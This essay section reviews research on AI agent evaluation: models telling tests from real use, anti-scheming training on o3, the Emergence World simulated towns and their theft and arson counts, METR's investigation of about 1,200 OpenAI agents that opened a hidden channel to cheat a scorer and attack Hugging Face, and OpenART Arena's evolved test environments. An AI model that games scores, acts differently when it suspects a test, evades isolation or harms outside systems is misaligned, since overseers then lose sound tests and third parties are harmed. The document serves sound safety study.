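Ofria's Avida organisms recognised a test because his filter deleted those that didn't. Language models have not been filtered this way, but they can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. These figures are for models from 2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

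Test recognition in the sense used for Avida requires a change in behaviour, not just the ability to tell the two apart. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed this kind of reasoning, covert actions became more common again. So part of the improvement, though apparently not all of it, came from recognising the test.

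A model that has read about benchmarks could recognise one even if training never selected for that. Or training could have rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, which would be closer to what happened in Avida. In either case, testers can try the remedy that partly worked for Ofria, which was to make the test resemble normal conditions. This is harder for agents that browse the internet, because the tester has to imitate far more than a set of random input numbers.

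### Five towns of ten agents

Emergence World, a simulated town that runs continuously for weeks, is meant to reproduce some of that wider setting. Its agents see live weather and news, have limited internet access, keep diaries and vote on rules. They have more than 120 tools, and they must earn energy or die.

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's account of its own system, describes five 15-day runs that started from identical conditions, each with a town of ten agents. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson.

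| Model | Recorded offences | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

In *Emergence World*, an offence is a successful punch, theft or act of arson, according to the longer paper by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026). The agents had a separate tool for each, so the designers had supplied the means of committing each offence and forbidden its use. Similarly, Jha and colleagues supplied a STEAL instruction and watched whether programs would use it.

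The Gemini town recorded almost four times as many offences as the Grok town, but the Grok town lasted only about a quarter as long. Both averaged 4.6 offences per agent per day, assuming ten agents in each town over 15 days for Gemini and four for Grok. The true Grok rate must be higher if some agents died before the fourth day. In the mixed town, offences rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI reports that offences stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler reason to expect a plateau.

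The company ran each configuration "several" times, without giving the number, and published one representative run of each. It says the figures varied but the general pattern did not. The number of runs matters most for Claude's count of zero offences, because each town is only one observation. Even if four runs had no offences, the bound for null results would allow offences in up to 53% of Claude towns. The company doesn't report whether the count was zero in every run.

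Its most interesting claim is that agents running on Claude committed offences in the mixed town, although they had committed none when they lived only with each other. Emergence AI attributes this to their neighbours, from whom they "learned" coercion. That may be right, but most agents in the mixed town were dying, and an agent short of energy has a reason to steal whoever its neighbours are. Separating these explanations would require putting some Claude agents in a town with equally scarce energy but peaceful neighbours, and others in a violent town with plenty of energy. The published runs include neither. Agreement in the Claude-only town is just as hard to interpret. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, but ten copies of one model could easily vote alike without persuading each other.

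The two accounts also differ on whether the models caused the differences in the counts. Akkil and colleagues write that a high count under identical rules is attributable to the model. Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models, which is the safer reading, especially since the Claude agents behaved differently depending on which other agents they were with. Akkil and colleagues also report that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and they hope early data could predict later outcomes. But two of the five towns had no living agents by then, so their outcomes were easy to predict.

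*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune report, describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup. The company's account of the experiment ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures, which the company did not test in any of the five towns. A company that sells AI to businesses may benefit if those businesses come to see ordinary agents as unsafe, so the striking totals need independent replication. Akkil and colleagues say they have released the prompts, configurations and logs, which should make replication easier.

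Outside researchers have been cautious. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University calls the platform a way to "stress-test a possibility space" rather than a forecast. She adds that open-ended environments make causes harder to isolate. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway, warns against reading too much into single runs.

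Emergence World is also only partly open, mostly in what its agents can read. News and weather come in from outside, but a punch or a fire affects only the simulated town, and the software blocks any tool call whose conditions the agent has not met.

### Agents that should have been alone

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated in a setting where their actions reached the outside world. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the incident.

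METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

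Hundreds of agents with impossible tasks may all try to cheat without coordinating, because they have the same training, similar instructions and the same problem. METR found evidence of coordination by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. Some agents handed out assignments that others carried out, and one agent organised much of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to that agent, so the true share could be between about 15% and 50%. The agents also reached milestones together that, in METR's judgement, they could not have reached separately.

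Several parts of this resemble the evolved cases. The agents were looking for loopholes in a score, and they shared a piece of infrastructure that its operators had not thought of as a channel. GenProg's repair candidates had also shared a folder, though only by accident. Most of the agents were also copies, with about 95% running on one internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Similarly, the robots in groups of clones revealed the position of the food, somewhat to their own disadvantage.

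The agents' behaviour resembled the robots', but it arose differently. Nothing bred the agents during the few days of the incident, and an agent that helped left no more copies than one that didn't. If selection or something like it shaped their willingness to help, it did so earlier, in training. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but whether that explains the behaviour was outside the scope of the investigation.

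Other parts depend on language and prior knowledge. The robots had to evolve a meaning for their blue light, but an agent that opened the message board could read it immediately. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and they could describe plans, divide up work and ask for help. They also knew how automatic scoring tends to work, and they reasoned about a check on their transcripts that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. No evolved program in the earlier experiments responded to a test that did not exist. Finally, the agents had real tools and reached another company's systems, while a parasite in Tierra can only take up space in Tierra.

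A closed testbed would probably not have predicted the message board, because the channel itself was unexpected. The builder of a testbed decides which channels exist, even in experiments on signalling. A testbed could still have shown that copies with a common goal and a shared place to write tend to help each other, and that blocking one channel may only move the communication to another. METR did find communication outside the main board, although it was probably only a small share of the total.

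The incident also casts doubt on control groups of isolated agents, since OpenAI believed it was running tens of thousands of agents separately. If isolation fails, the control group is contaminated, and the bound for null results no longer holds because the runs are not independent. A tester therefore has to check isolation, for instance by planting a harmless marker in one agent's workspace and looking for it in the others.

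METR's account has its own limits, which METR describes at length. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. There was too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and they sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. METR saw no sign that they lied but could not rule it out. Models with the same training may share blind spots, which is a good reason to use at least one unrelated model for such work.

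### Searching over environments instead of agents

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves test environments for language-model agents, much as maps were evolved to test a navigation robot. The system keeps the agent, its task and a hidden set of safety rules fixed, and evolves the surroundings the agent sees, such as its files, tools and stored notes. After each round, an automatic evaluator scores whether the agent broke a safety rule, and the search uses the score to choose the next changes.

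Chen and colleagues built more than 10,000 scenarios in 50 fields of work. The typical scenario takes 97 tool calls, long enough for an early change to matter much later. They ran 15 deployed agents on five models, for a total of 75 combinations, and their search produced a safety failure in 85.0% of attempts. In simple scenarios, evolving the whole environment was only 1.8 to 2.7% more successful than evolving the instructions alone. In the most complex scenarios, the advantage was 17.2 to 17.6%.

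The 85% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The search keeps the best result from several rounds and learns from each. Even without learning, an attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in eight independent rounds with probability

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

The comparison between agents is more useful to a developer. After Chen and colleagues controlled for the underlying model and how well each agent did its normal work, the choice of agent software explained a further 7.6% of the variation in failures. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in safety, and testing the model alone would miss the difference.

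The search can change only what its designers have authorised, and it targets one agent at a time, so it would not cover a message board like the one in July. To look for coordination, it would have to vary what several agents share and score them by how much each one's actions depend on the others.
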